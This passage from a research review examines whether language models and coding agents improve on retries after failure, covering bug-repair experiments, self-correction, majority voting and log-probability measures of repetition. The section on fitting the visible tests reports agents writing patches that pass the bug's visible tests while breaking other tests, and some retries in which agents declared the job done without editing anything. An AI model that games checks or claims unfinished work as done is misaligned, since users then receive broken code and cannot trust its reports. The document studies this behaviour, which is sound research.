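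After seeing the main results, Ye and colleagues examined the retries to find out what the added information changed. Of the 181 plain retries, 56 ended without an edit to a source file, including 22 in which the agent declared the job done without changing anything. Of the retries with the transcript, only 25 ended without an edit, including 4 in which the agent declared the job done.

The added information did not help the agent choose a better file. Under every prompt, 94–98% of the retries that edited any source file edited one that the official fix had changed. There was almost no room for improvement, because most of the fixes involved a single file.

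Only 1 of the 215 retries that did not edit a correct file passed. Plain retries edited a correct file 67.4% of the time, and 44.3% of those retries passed. Retries with the transcript edited a correct file 84.5% of the time, and 46.4% of those passed. If the transcript had raised only the share of retries that edited a correct file, the recovery rate would have risen from 30% to 37%, which is about four-fifths of the observed gain. This breakdown is rough because the additional edits may have involved easier or harder failures than the others.

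Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from attempting a repair at all, and there is little sign that the repairs were better. The transcript may have discouraged the agent from giving up early. It also contained the results of earlier commands, so the agent could skip some exploration, which matters when it has only eight responses. An agent with a larger budget might have made more edits in its plain retries too.

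### A larger model and a notice-only control

Ye and colleagues repeated three of the arms with the larger gpt-5.4, which left 85 failures on the same 75 bugs. Compared with plain retries, the transcript raised the recovery rate by 10.6 points and the lesson by 7.1, but both intervals extended well below zero. The recovery rate was again lower with the lesson than with the transcript, this time by 3.5 points (−14.1 to +8.2).

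Before this run, the researchers predicted that both the transcript and the lesson would lead to more edits. The transcript raised the share of retries with an edit by 14.1 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The lesson raised it by 5.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so the prediction as a whole failed.

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether the notice of failure alone could explain the gains. They drew new retries for both models and added a notice-only arm.

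| Retry prompt | gpt-5.4-mini, 156 failures | gpt-5.4, 85 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28% | 48% |
| Notice only | 31% | 41% |
| Transcript | 43% | 58% |
| Lesson | 37% | 47% |

The notice had no significant effect on either model. The smaller model recovered 12.2 points more with the transcript than with the notice (+4.2 to +20.0, corrected p = 0.033). The larger model recovered 16.5 points more with the transcript, but this difference was not significant after correction.

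The result for the smaller model was the only significant one among twelve planned comparisons. The correction covered three comparisons at a time, and correcting for all twelve would raise the p-value to about 0.13. The smaller model's run also stopped early because of a technical error, so 25 of its failures are missing.

Retries with the transcript did better than plain retries in both rounds and for both models, by 9 to 15 points. Each round used new retries, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance in a single batch. But all four comparisons used the same set of bugs, so they provide little evidence about other projects.

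None of the arms used placebo feedback, such as a transcript of a failed attempt at a different bug. That would help show whether the relevant content mattered or whether any long record of work would have made the agent less likely to stop early.

### Fitting the visible tests

A patch can pass the tests for a reported bug and still break something else. Liufu and colleagues describe a routine in the web framework Django that crashed when the number of processing passes was set to zero, because a variable was initialized only inside the loop. One patch moved the initialization before the loop. This fixed the crash and passed the bug's test, but the variable no longer reset on each pass, and 30 other tests failed. Another patch initialized the variable both before and inside the loop, and it broke nothing.

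Ye and colleagues counted a retry as successful if it passed the bug-exposing tests, which the agent could see and run. They later ran the project's full test suite on each successful patch and looked for tests that passed with the official fix but failed with the agent's patch.

| Retry prompt | Passed the visible tests | Of these, broke other tests | Gain over plain retry without these, in points |
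|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 3 | |
| Transcript | 71 | 11 | +5.0 |
| Lesson | 67 | 3 | +7.2 |
| Digest | 64 | 9 | +2.2 |
| Lesson and digest | 72 | 16 | +2.8 |

The combined prompt had the largest gain on the visible tests, but most of that gain disappeared under the stricter standard, where the lesson had the largest gain. The intervals for the gains under that standard all include zero, so the new ranking is no more certain than the old one.

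Breakages were most common in the three arms where the agent saw test results from its failed attempt. An agent that sees which check its last patch failed may write the next one to pass that check without fixing the underlying problem. Ye and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because the counts are small and they planned the analysis after the experiment.

Another possible explanation is that informed retries solved harder bugs, where any patch is more likely to have side effects. The lesson arm is some evidence against this, since it recovered 13 more failures than plain retries without causing more breakages.

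Some of the broken tests also had little to do with correct behaviour. The code formatter Black checks that its own source follows its formatting rules, and the progress-bar library tqdm has tests that measure timing. The pattern weakened but remained without these tests, with stricter gains of 6.1 points for the transcript, 6.7 for the lesson, 3.9 for the digest and 4.4 for the combination. An experimenter can reduce the problem by scoring retries on hidden tests, as İşcan did.

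### Why 181 failures were too few

Whether a retry passed depended far more on the failure than on the prompt. None of the five retries succeeded for 63 of the 181 failures, and all five succeeded for 17. The intraclass correlation between retries of the same failure was 0.40, where 1 would mean they always had the same outcome. The prompt accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in outcomes.

That leaves 101 failures that could show a difference between prompts. These were not fully independent, because the 181 failures came from only 52 bugs, with up to six failures on one bug. A transcript that helps after one failure on a bug will probably help after the others too, so six failures on one bug are less evidence than one failure on each of six bugs. One project, Black, accounted for 62 of the failures.

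Results from a small set of bugs can be misleading. Technical problems interrupted the experiment after 46 of the planned 75 bugs, when the transcript led plain retries by 18.6 points (corrected p = 0.007), with 21 more recoveries on 113 failures. Ye and colleagues then ran the remaining 29 bugs, on which the transcript did 5.9 points worse than plain retries, with 4 fewer recoveries on 68 failures. This reduced its overall lead to 9.4 points. Had they stopped early, they would have reported a significant effect about twice as large as the final estimate.

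The standard errors from such a study show how many bugs a larger one would need. The standard error of a measured gain shrinks with the square root of the number of bugs, so the required number is

n = 52 × (2.8 × SE / δ)²

Here δ is the true gain the study should be able to detect, and SE is the standard error with 52 bugs. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a significance level of 5%, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The standard errors in the main experiment ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 points. Ye and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 7 points would take about 106 to 210 bugs with at least one failure, and a gain of 10 points would take 52 to 103. Correcting for four comparisons raises these ranges to 150–299 and 74–146.

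Testing stronger models requires larger benchmarks because they fail on fewer bugs. The smaller model failed at least once on 52 of the 75 bugs, so detecting a gain of 7 points would require roughly 150 to 300 bugs in total. The larger model failed on only 32, and would require about 250 to 490 if its standard errors followed the same pattern. More retries per failure would help only up to a point, because they would reduce the noise from individual attempts but not the variation between bugs.

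### Retries on SWE-bench Verified

Liufu and colleagues tested a larger sample, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, over three rounds of attempts. Their agent used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. After a failure, they reset the workspace and compared plain retries with retries in which the agent also received the failed patch and diagnostic output from the tests.

Plain retries recovered 13.7% of the failures and informed retries 11.6%. After conventional reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for successful independent attempts, plain retries recovered 18.6% and informed retries 15.7%. Informed retries recovered more than plain retries only in a version of the model whose training had included informed retries.

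The informed retries did worse than the plain ones, even though only the informed retries included feedback from the benchmark's official tests, which also determined the score. For this model, the feedback was either hard to use or not useful enough to offset the effect of seeing the failed patch.

The evidence of harm is weak. The untrained model had 1,081 failures over the three rounds, and the conventionally trained version had 917. A rough calculation that treats every retry as independent puts the two differences at about 1.5 and 1.6 standard errors, so either could be due to chance. The results make it unlikely that feedback gave these two versions a gain as large as the 9 to 15 points that Ye and colleagues estimated for their transcripts. Differences between the models may explain the discrepancy, but so may the larger budget of up to 100 steps per attempt that Liufu and colleagues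 allowed, which gave their agents less need of a head start.

### Agents on other tasks

Several other 2026 studies compared plain retries with retries that used information from earlier attempts, although none involved repairing existing software projects. On a scientific coding benchmark, *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) reports a pass rate of 31.6% for a plain retry and 36.8% for a retry with a structured record of one failure. If the benchmark had 38 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the difference was two tasks. A retry with a record distilled from three failed rounds reached 47.4%, but this method used more attempts, so the plain retry is not a fair baseline for it.

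*VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six trials at tasks such as filling in web forms and shopping online. It compared plain retries with three methods that carry written information from one trial to the next, in six combinations of model and benchmark. Reflexion did better than plain retries in four combinations, and ACE did better in five. None of the three methods beat plain retries in all six. In the one combination where ACE trailed, it solved 45% of the tasks and plain retries solved 50%.

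*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on a visual puzzle that they controlled through a screen. After a failure, the software restored the same board and cleared the agent's history, kept it, or replaced the restart notes with the agent's own account of what had gone wrong. The choice had no clear effect on how often the agents completed the puzzle. The same failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with a cleared history, 16 of 18 with the full history and 15 of 18 with the agent's account. The history may have made repetition more likely, but these counts come from only six original failures.

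Coding agents can also carry information forward without a formal retry, by continuing to work in one long session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied this in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, on four sets of open-ended problems with graded scores. When a session outgrows the model's context, the software compacts it by replacing older parts with a shorter version. After the first few compactions, further work in the same session improved results no faster than independent attempts would have, and often more slowly. With a large token budget, dividing the tokens among several separate sessions worked better.

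## Tests on reasoning and planning problems

A programmer can usually test a program, but someone who asks a model a maths question rarely has a known answer to check the model's against. A retry loop for such questions has to select which answers to keep and turn wrong answers into right ones. Only the second task can involve adaptation after failure, but many experiments measure both at once.

### The answer key as a stopping rule

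*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction with and without an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. With the key, the software stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

The table shows accuracy on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotPotQA.

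| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Two rounds with the key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| | HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| | HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When the loop uses the answer key, it never changes a right answer, so accuracy cannot fall, and even random changes to the wrong answers would raise the score. Every score fell without the key. GPT-3.5 dropped to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after the first round, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

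The gains with the answer key do not show that the reviews helped. On GSM8K, the loop recovered 35% of GPT-3.5's errors, but the comparison did not include plain retries, which might have recovered as many.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether some reported gains from self-correction arose because the first prompts were worse than the later ones. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on the task of writing text that contains a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

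### Transition rates between right and wrong answers

Two probabilities separately measure how often a model keeps right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. The right-to-right rate, c, is the probability that a revised answer is right if the previous one was right. The wrong-to-right rate, w, is the probability that a revised answer is right if the previous one was wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls c the confidence level and w the critique score.

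Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used these rates to predict accuracy over several rounds. If a_t is the probability of a right answer after t rounds, then

a_t = c × a_(t−1) + w × (1 − a_(t−1))

The first term is the share of answers that are right and stay right, and the second is the share that are wrong and become right. If c and w stay constant, accuracy approaches w / (1 − c + w), and its distance from that limit is multiplied by c − w each round.

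Under independent resampling, a new answer to a single task is right with probability p, whatever the previous answer was. Both rates therefore equal p, their difference is zero, and accuracy stays at p in every round.

Adaptation requires w to be higher than p, but accuracy can rise even when w is lower. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time (p), keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (w). One round of revision raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, and further rounds bring it close to 86%. But a fresh draw would have corrected 60% of the wrong answers, twice as many as revision does. Accuracy rises only because the model keeps most of its right answers.

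Averaging the rates over a benchmark introduces the effect of difficulty again. Right answers come mostly from easy tasks, so even independent resampling gives a higher c than w. With the mean success rate μ and the intraclass correlation ρ from the earlier calculation of recovery rates,

c = μ + ρ(1 − μ) and w = μ(1 − ρ)

and their difference is exactly ρ. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, independent attempts give a c of 0.82 and a w of 0.18. A gap between the averaged rates is therefore not evidence that revisions depend on earlier answers. The predicted limit is more informative, because under independent resampling it equals μ, the accuracy of the first answers.

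Yang and colleagues found that their formula closely matched five rounds of self-correction across several models and benchmarks. They also planted first answers, varying the share that were correct from none to all, and accuracy always converged to the same value. Independent resampling would also produce this result, since a fresh draw ignores the planted answer.

If an answer key prevents right answers from being changed, c equals 1 and accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − w)^t × (1 − a_0). On a single task with w = p, this is pass@k with k = t + 1. For a whole benchmark, the formula can overestimate accuracy, because w falls from round to round as the easier tasks are solved.

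### Eliminating wrong options

On multiple-choice questions, a model can recover from a failure without understanding its error. With four options, guessing at random among the answers not yet rejected succeeds one time in three on the first retry and, if that fails, one time in two on the second, so two such retries recover two thirds of failures.

CommonSenseQA has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would recover about half of the failures. In the experiment with the answer key, GPT-3.5 recovered 57% of its failures, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 recovered 7 of 36 (19%), while guessing would have recovered about 18. It may have kept returning to the answer it assigned the highest probability.

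*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it had failed, using eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model saw its wrong reasoning beside the correct answer and wrote a short hint that did not reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. When the model received a statement that its previous answer was wrong instead of the hint, accuracy still rose by 2.45 points.

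More than half of the gain might therefore have occurred without the hint. The comparison is approximate because the notice experiment left out some combinations of model and benchmark. It also had models give only the final answer, which may have reduced the reasoning in those retries.

Averaging the published gains by answer format shows how much the notice depended on the number of options.

| Answer format | Benchmarks | Average gain from the notice, in points |
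|---|---|---|
| Free number | ASDiv, GSM8K | 0.9 |
| Five options | AQuA, AR-LSAT | 2.7 |
| Yes or no | Sports Understanding | 4.8 |

Gemma 2 2B alone accounts for about four fifths of the total gain on the five-option questions. But the overall order fits Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's explanation that being told "incorrect" narrows the choice.

On yes-or-no questions, every model would have scored perfectly by switching to the other answer after each failure. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 11.0 points, so the models probably switched far less often. One reason may be that the retry prompt, as the paper describes it, contained the question and the notice but not the previous answer, so the models could not reliably rule that answer out.

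The hints were often vague or illogical, even though the models had the correct answer when they wrote them. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. A manual check of 100 examples of similar difficulty found the same tendency, so it may not be due only to harder questions producing both longer hints and more failures.

### Does the content of criticism matter?

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested the effect of criticism on graph colouring. The task is to colour each point in a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can be hard, but a simple program can check one by going through the connections.

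GPT-4 correctly coloured 16 of 100 small networks in one attempt. When it also criticised its own colourings, for up to 15 further rounds, its final answer was correct for only one network. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but did not accept any of those colourings as correct. In 39 cases it reported conflicts that did not exist and tried another colouring. The one correct final answer came in the last round, when no attempts were left.

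Stechly and colleagues then used a reliable program to decide when to stop, and varied the feedback GPT-4 received after each failure: only a statement that the colouring was wrong, the first conflict, or a list of every conflict. GPT-4 solved close to 40% of the networks with each type of feedback. It did equally well when the program decided when to stop but the feedback was GPT-4's own criticism. Because much of that criticism was false, this condition works much like placebo feedback.

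Finally, they drew 15 independent answers per network at a temperature of 1 and had the program check for a correct one. This also solved 40%. The improvement from 16% to 40% therefore required only repeated attempts and a checker that could identify a correct answer.

The failures may have influenced later attempts despite the tie. As in code repair, the benefit of useful feedback and a bias toward the earlier answer could offset each other. The loops also ran at temperature zero, so the text added after each failure probably caused most of the changes between attempts. With only 100 networks, a difference of ten points could easily have gone undetected. But if an accurate list of errors had helped GPT-4 a lot, it should have done better with that list than with false criticism or fresh draws.

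Work on planning suggests a similar conclusion about loops without a reliable checker. Yang and colleagues cite a companion study by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), as one in which accuracy fell after self-correction.

### Self-correction at equal token cost

Without an answer key, the natural baseline is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among independent samples. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds and nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine samples scored 88.2%.

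*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) extended this comparison to seven methods and counted every token they generated. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The methods included a single chain of thought, planning before solving, debate, Self-Refine and Reflexion. No method had access to the answer key. The 7B model ran only four methods, which gave 36 comparisons in total.

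For each question, Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions and calculated the accuracy and token use of a majority vote over smaller groups of them. The resulting curve of accuracy against token use let him compare each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

No method did significantly better than the vote. In ten of the 36 comparisons, the method did significantly worse after correction for the number of methods tested in each setting. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The table gives the differences in percentage points for the three methods that always included self-inspection, with asterisks on the ten significant results.

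| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Reflexion, forced to retry | Model picks from eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

All 18 differences are negative. At 7B, the two methods that rewrite answers were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

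#### When Reflexion never reflects

The table shows a forced version of Reflexion because the ordinary version retries only if the model labels its answer wrong. The 1.5B model labeled all 300 of its answers right, so it never retried. Its GSM8K score of 74.0% was 3.9 points above the baseline at the same low compute, and this gain could have been mistaken for a benefit of reflection. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. Experimenters therefore need to report how often a loop retries.

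#### Rewriting without a verdict

The results for Self-Refine and forced Reflexion do not measure adaptation after failure. Neither method received feedback on whether an answer was wrong, so both revised right and wrong answers alike. Their final scores combine the two transition rates, so comparing those scores with a vote's does not show whether w was above or below p.

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single answer at temperature zero, while using about five to six times as many tokens. Either it changed few answers, or its corrections and new errors cancelled out. It trails voting with the same number of tokens mainly because voting improves on the single answer.

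Some of the losses on MATH-500 also come from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off long solutions before the final answer. This hurts a method with a single final answer more than a vote, which can still produce the right answer when a few samples are unfinished. On the 109 questions where every method finished at 7B, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Those questions were probably easier than average, so neither figure is clearly correct. Rewriting still scored lower on GSM8K, where there were no unreadable answers.

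#### Picking the best of eight samples

The last column of the table shows a test of selection alone. The model generated eight independent solutions, then selected one as most likely to be right. Mirzaei also took a majority vote over the same eight solutions, so only the selection method differed.

| Model and benchmark | Average single sample | Model's pick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
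| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

In most settings, the model's pick was little better than a sample chosen at random. The 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, which would produce this result. At 7B, majority voting's lead over the model's pick was within the range of chance, largely because the larger model usually picked the majority answer. When the two answers differed and exactly one was right, it was more often the majority answer, although there were few such cases.

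These results cover only small models not trained as judges, on questions where one can count how often each answer occurs. Essays have no majority answer, so majority voting cannot serve as a baseline for them.

### Ten rounds of near-ideal feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poor self-criticism is the only obstacle to correcting errors by giving models better feedback. It used three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, for some benchmarks, a full solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested model then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

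Every model fell short of its target accuracy, an estimate of what it would have reached if it had used all the feedback it received. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models remained 15–25% below the target. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3–8%. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 16.

The model o4-mini sorted the two Claude versions' remaining failures on four benchmarks by cause, and attributed 63–100% of them to the solver not following sound feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time on a sample, but one published example shows how hard it can be to tell whether the solver or the feedback was at fault. Llama 4 Scout had named wheat as the crop that began an agricultural revolution. The feedback implied that another cereal came first but never plainly ruled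 out wheat, and the model answered wheat again.

#### How much did the feedback help?

For the Llama models, Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that told the model only that its answer was wrong. Both versions included the earlier answers in the prompt, so the difference in accuracy comes from the content of the feedback. Compared with this minimal feedback, detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy from 46.6% to 73.3% on AIME and from 85.9% to 96.5% on GPQA. Across the three Llama models, the gains were 27 to 33 points on AIME, or 8 to 10 of its 30 problems, and 7 to 13 points on GPQA.

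These effects are large, so "friction" describes only half of the result. But the feedback came from a model that had the answer, so it could reveal part of the solution as well as explain the error. The same hints might have helped on a first attempt. This objection also applies to expert explanations of faulty code.

#### The missing resampling arm

None of the main experiments drew fresh answers from the original prompt, so it is unclear whether the models with feedback did better than pass@10. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. This also happens with plain retries, so the plateau alone is not evidence of resistance to feedback.

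On multiple-choice questions, blind guessing can serve as a substitute baseline. GPQA questions have four options, so ten blind guesses include the right one 94.4% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). Llama 4 Maverick reached only 85.9% when its only feedback was whether its answer was correct. A model that never repeated a rejected option would have solved every question by its fourth answer. Jiang and colleagues confirm that models often returned to the same one or two options, even after being told repeatedly that these were wrong.

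The models therefore made poor use of the simplest information in a failure, which is that the answer was wrong. The repetition has two possible causes. Seeing the old answer in the prompt may have made the model more likely to give it again, or the model may have favoured that answer so strongly that it would have chosen it in fresh draws too. Separating the two would require the missing arm, in which the model retries without seeing its old answer.

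Jiang and colleagues tried to force more variety. Raising the temperature from round to round helped little. They then drew 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy improved further but remained below the target. This method uses earlier failures, but the software, not the model, eliminates the failed answers, and the extra draws require far more computation than an ordinary retry.

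#### Revision with and without feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a control without feedback, although it also lacks fresh draws. Two models, one large and one small, revised 2,000 deliberately corrupted responses. The large model fixed the problem in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it. The small one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

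Much of the apparent response to feedback would therefore have happened in any revision, especially with the larger model. The remaining gain partly reflects the scoring, which was based on whether the revision solved the issue named in the feedback, even though the model was told about that issue in only one of the two arms.

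## How a failed attempt in the prompt changes the next one

A recovery rate measures only how often retries pass, so a failure can change what a model is likely to write without changing the rate. Verma's similarity scores detected such changes, but he had to generate every retry to calculate them. The model's output probabilities provide a more direct measure and require no retries. An experimenter can take one wrong answer and calculate how likely the model is to write it, first from the original prompt and then from a prompt that records it as a failure.

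### Corrective gain

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) applied this idea to small agents that use software tools. Such an agent writes a call, for example to look up a contact, and the software adds the call and its result to the prompt. For a failed call a, he defined the corrective gain as

G = log p(a | prompt before the attempt) − log p(a | the same prompt, then a and its error message)

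The probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The gain is positive when the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as a developer would hope, and negative when it makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Gumaan tested six open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. He broke correct calls in fixed ways, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out an argument, so every model faced the same failures. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −1.03 nats per token. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a rise of 1.03 nats multiplies a probability by e^1.03, or about 2.8. Gumaan describes this as a change in the odds, which is nearly the same when the probability is small. The factors multiply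 across tokens, so a rise of 1.03 nats per token would take the probability of a ten-token call from 0.001% to about 30%.

In a second test, three of the models saw MBPP programs with one deliberate bug each, along with the real output of the Python interpreter. The figure was again close to one nat per token.

For whole calls, the average gain of −17.4 nats corresponds to a factor of about 35 million, which is possible only because the broken calls were extremely unlikely at first. To get a more readable number, Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones, and calculated the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability. On average, this share rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

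| Model | Gain per token, in nats | Share before the failure | Share after | Exact repeats after, with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

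The last column shows how often greedy decoding would have reproduced the failed call exactly. The average is 19%, up from 0% before the failure, but almost all of it comes from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3 had the most negative gain per token and never repeated a call exactly, so a large change in log-probability doesn't necessarily change what the model writes.

The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call gained 13.1 nats more than the correct call did.

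### The text of the call and the news that it failed

Recording a failure puts the text of the call into the prompt and also states that the call did not work. To separate the two effects, Gumaan kept the call and replaced its error message with a neutral acknowledgement, which gave no sign of success or failure. The total change is then the sum of two parts:

−G = text effect + marking effect

The text effect is the change in log-probability from adding the call and the neutral acknowledgement to the original prompt. The marking effect is the further change from replacing the acknowledgement with the error message. If the models had used the error message to avoid the failed call, the marking effect would have been negative.

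In the office test, the text effect was 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The marking effect was also positive, at 2.8 nats, so the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Gumaan attributes this to error messages often naming the tool and the argument again. Padding the acknowledgement to the length of the error message did not shrink the text effect, so the extra prompt length does not explain that effect.

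In the programming test, the marking effect was in the right direction. For SmolLM2 360M, including the faulty program in the prompt raised its log-probability by 71 nats, and adding the interpreter's error output lowered it by only 0.7 nats, which is far too little to matter.

Gumaan also invented a success message for each failed call. For five of the six models, reporting success instead of failure had little effect on repetition, changing the log-probability of writing the call again by less than one nat.

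His placebo, in which a different wrong call fails, measures how much of the effect depends on the exact text. In the two models he tested this way, the call under study was 13.7 nats less likely after the other call's failure than after its own, which is roughly 70% of the total effect. The share due to the exact text is probably higher, since the two calls shared much of their text.

### Remedies for repetition

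If the text of the failed call is the main cause of repetition, rewording the error message should help little. Gumaan found that shortening the message, adding a hint about the correct argument, or explicitly telling the model not to repeat a failed call made no measurable difference. Quoting the call in the error message made repetition 0.7 nats more likely, and repetition was 3.3 nats more likely when the prompt showed the same call failing twice rather than once.

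Removing the text worked much better. When the software replaced the call with a short description, such as a note that an argument had the wrong format, 76% of the effect disappeared. In two models he also tried a bare statement that the first attempt had failed, which removed slightly more of the effect than the description did. The bare statement is a notice-only control, so these models repeated the call mainly because they saw its text, and being told of a failure contributed little.

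A ban during decoding stops the model from repeating a failed call and leaves the prompt unchanged. If the tokens written so far match a failed call up to its last token, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token instead would also exclude the corrected call, which often begins the same way.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5 0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

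| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved out of 24 | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message kept | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced by a description | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Kept, with a ban on repeating | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 8 | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted from the prompt | 8 | 80% | 67% |

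The ban and the description reduced repetition but did not raise the number of solved tasks. In one run under the ban, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the call no longer counted as a repeat but still had the error. Another 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software required a call, and changing the record of failures would not fix that problem.

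Of the five treatments Gumaan compared with the standard record, only the instruction increased the number of solved tasks, and its effect on repetition was within the range of chance. The gain of four tasks is weak evidence, because even if the instruction had lost none of the tasks solved with the standard record, a two-sided exact McNemar test would give p = 0.125, and this was one of five comparisons. The results do show that repetition and success can change independently, so a drop in the probability of repeating a failure is not in itself adaptation.

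### Why deleting the failure led to more repetition

Deleting the failed call gave the worst repetition in the table, whereas in other experiments plain retries, which also omit the failure, did as well as informed retries or better. The results differ because the experiments used different decoding.

Once Gumaan's software had deleted the failed call, the prompt was the same as before the attempt. Greedy decoding from the same prompt produces the same call, so the agent repeated its mistake until it ran out of steps. The 80% repeat rate is about as high as this measure can go, because an agent that fails at its second step and repeats the call until the limit makes five failed calls, four of which are repeats.

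Sampling can keep the model from repeating the same failed call. Suppose the call has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 95%. With greedy decoding, the model writes that call every time. With sampling at temperature 1, it writes the call with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, and something else in the other 64% of retries. Verma and İşcan both drew their plain retries at temperature 0.8. Gumaan limits his finding to greedy decoding and expects sampling to supply the missing variety.

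*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated revision with independent sampling in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When the model repeatedly revised its own last answer, its accuracy gradually fell. When it drew independent answers from a clean prompt and took a majority vote, accuracy rose with the number of answers. Part of that rise comes from voting, but the model clearly did not stay stuck on its first mistake when the prompt was clean.

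The two halves of Gumaan's study also seem to give conflicting results for clean prompts, but they used different kinds of failure. The constructed failures were mistakes that the models would hardly ever have made themselves, and greedy decoding from the clean prompt never produced them. In the free runs, each failed call had been the model's first choice, and greedy decoding from the clean prompt nearly always produced it again.

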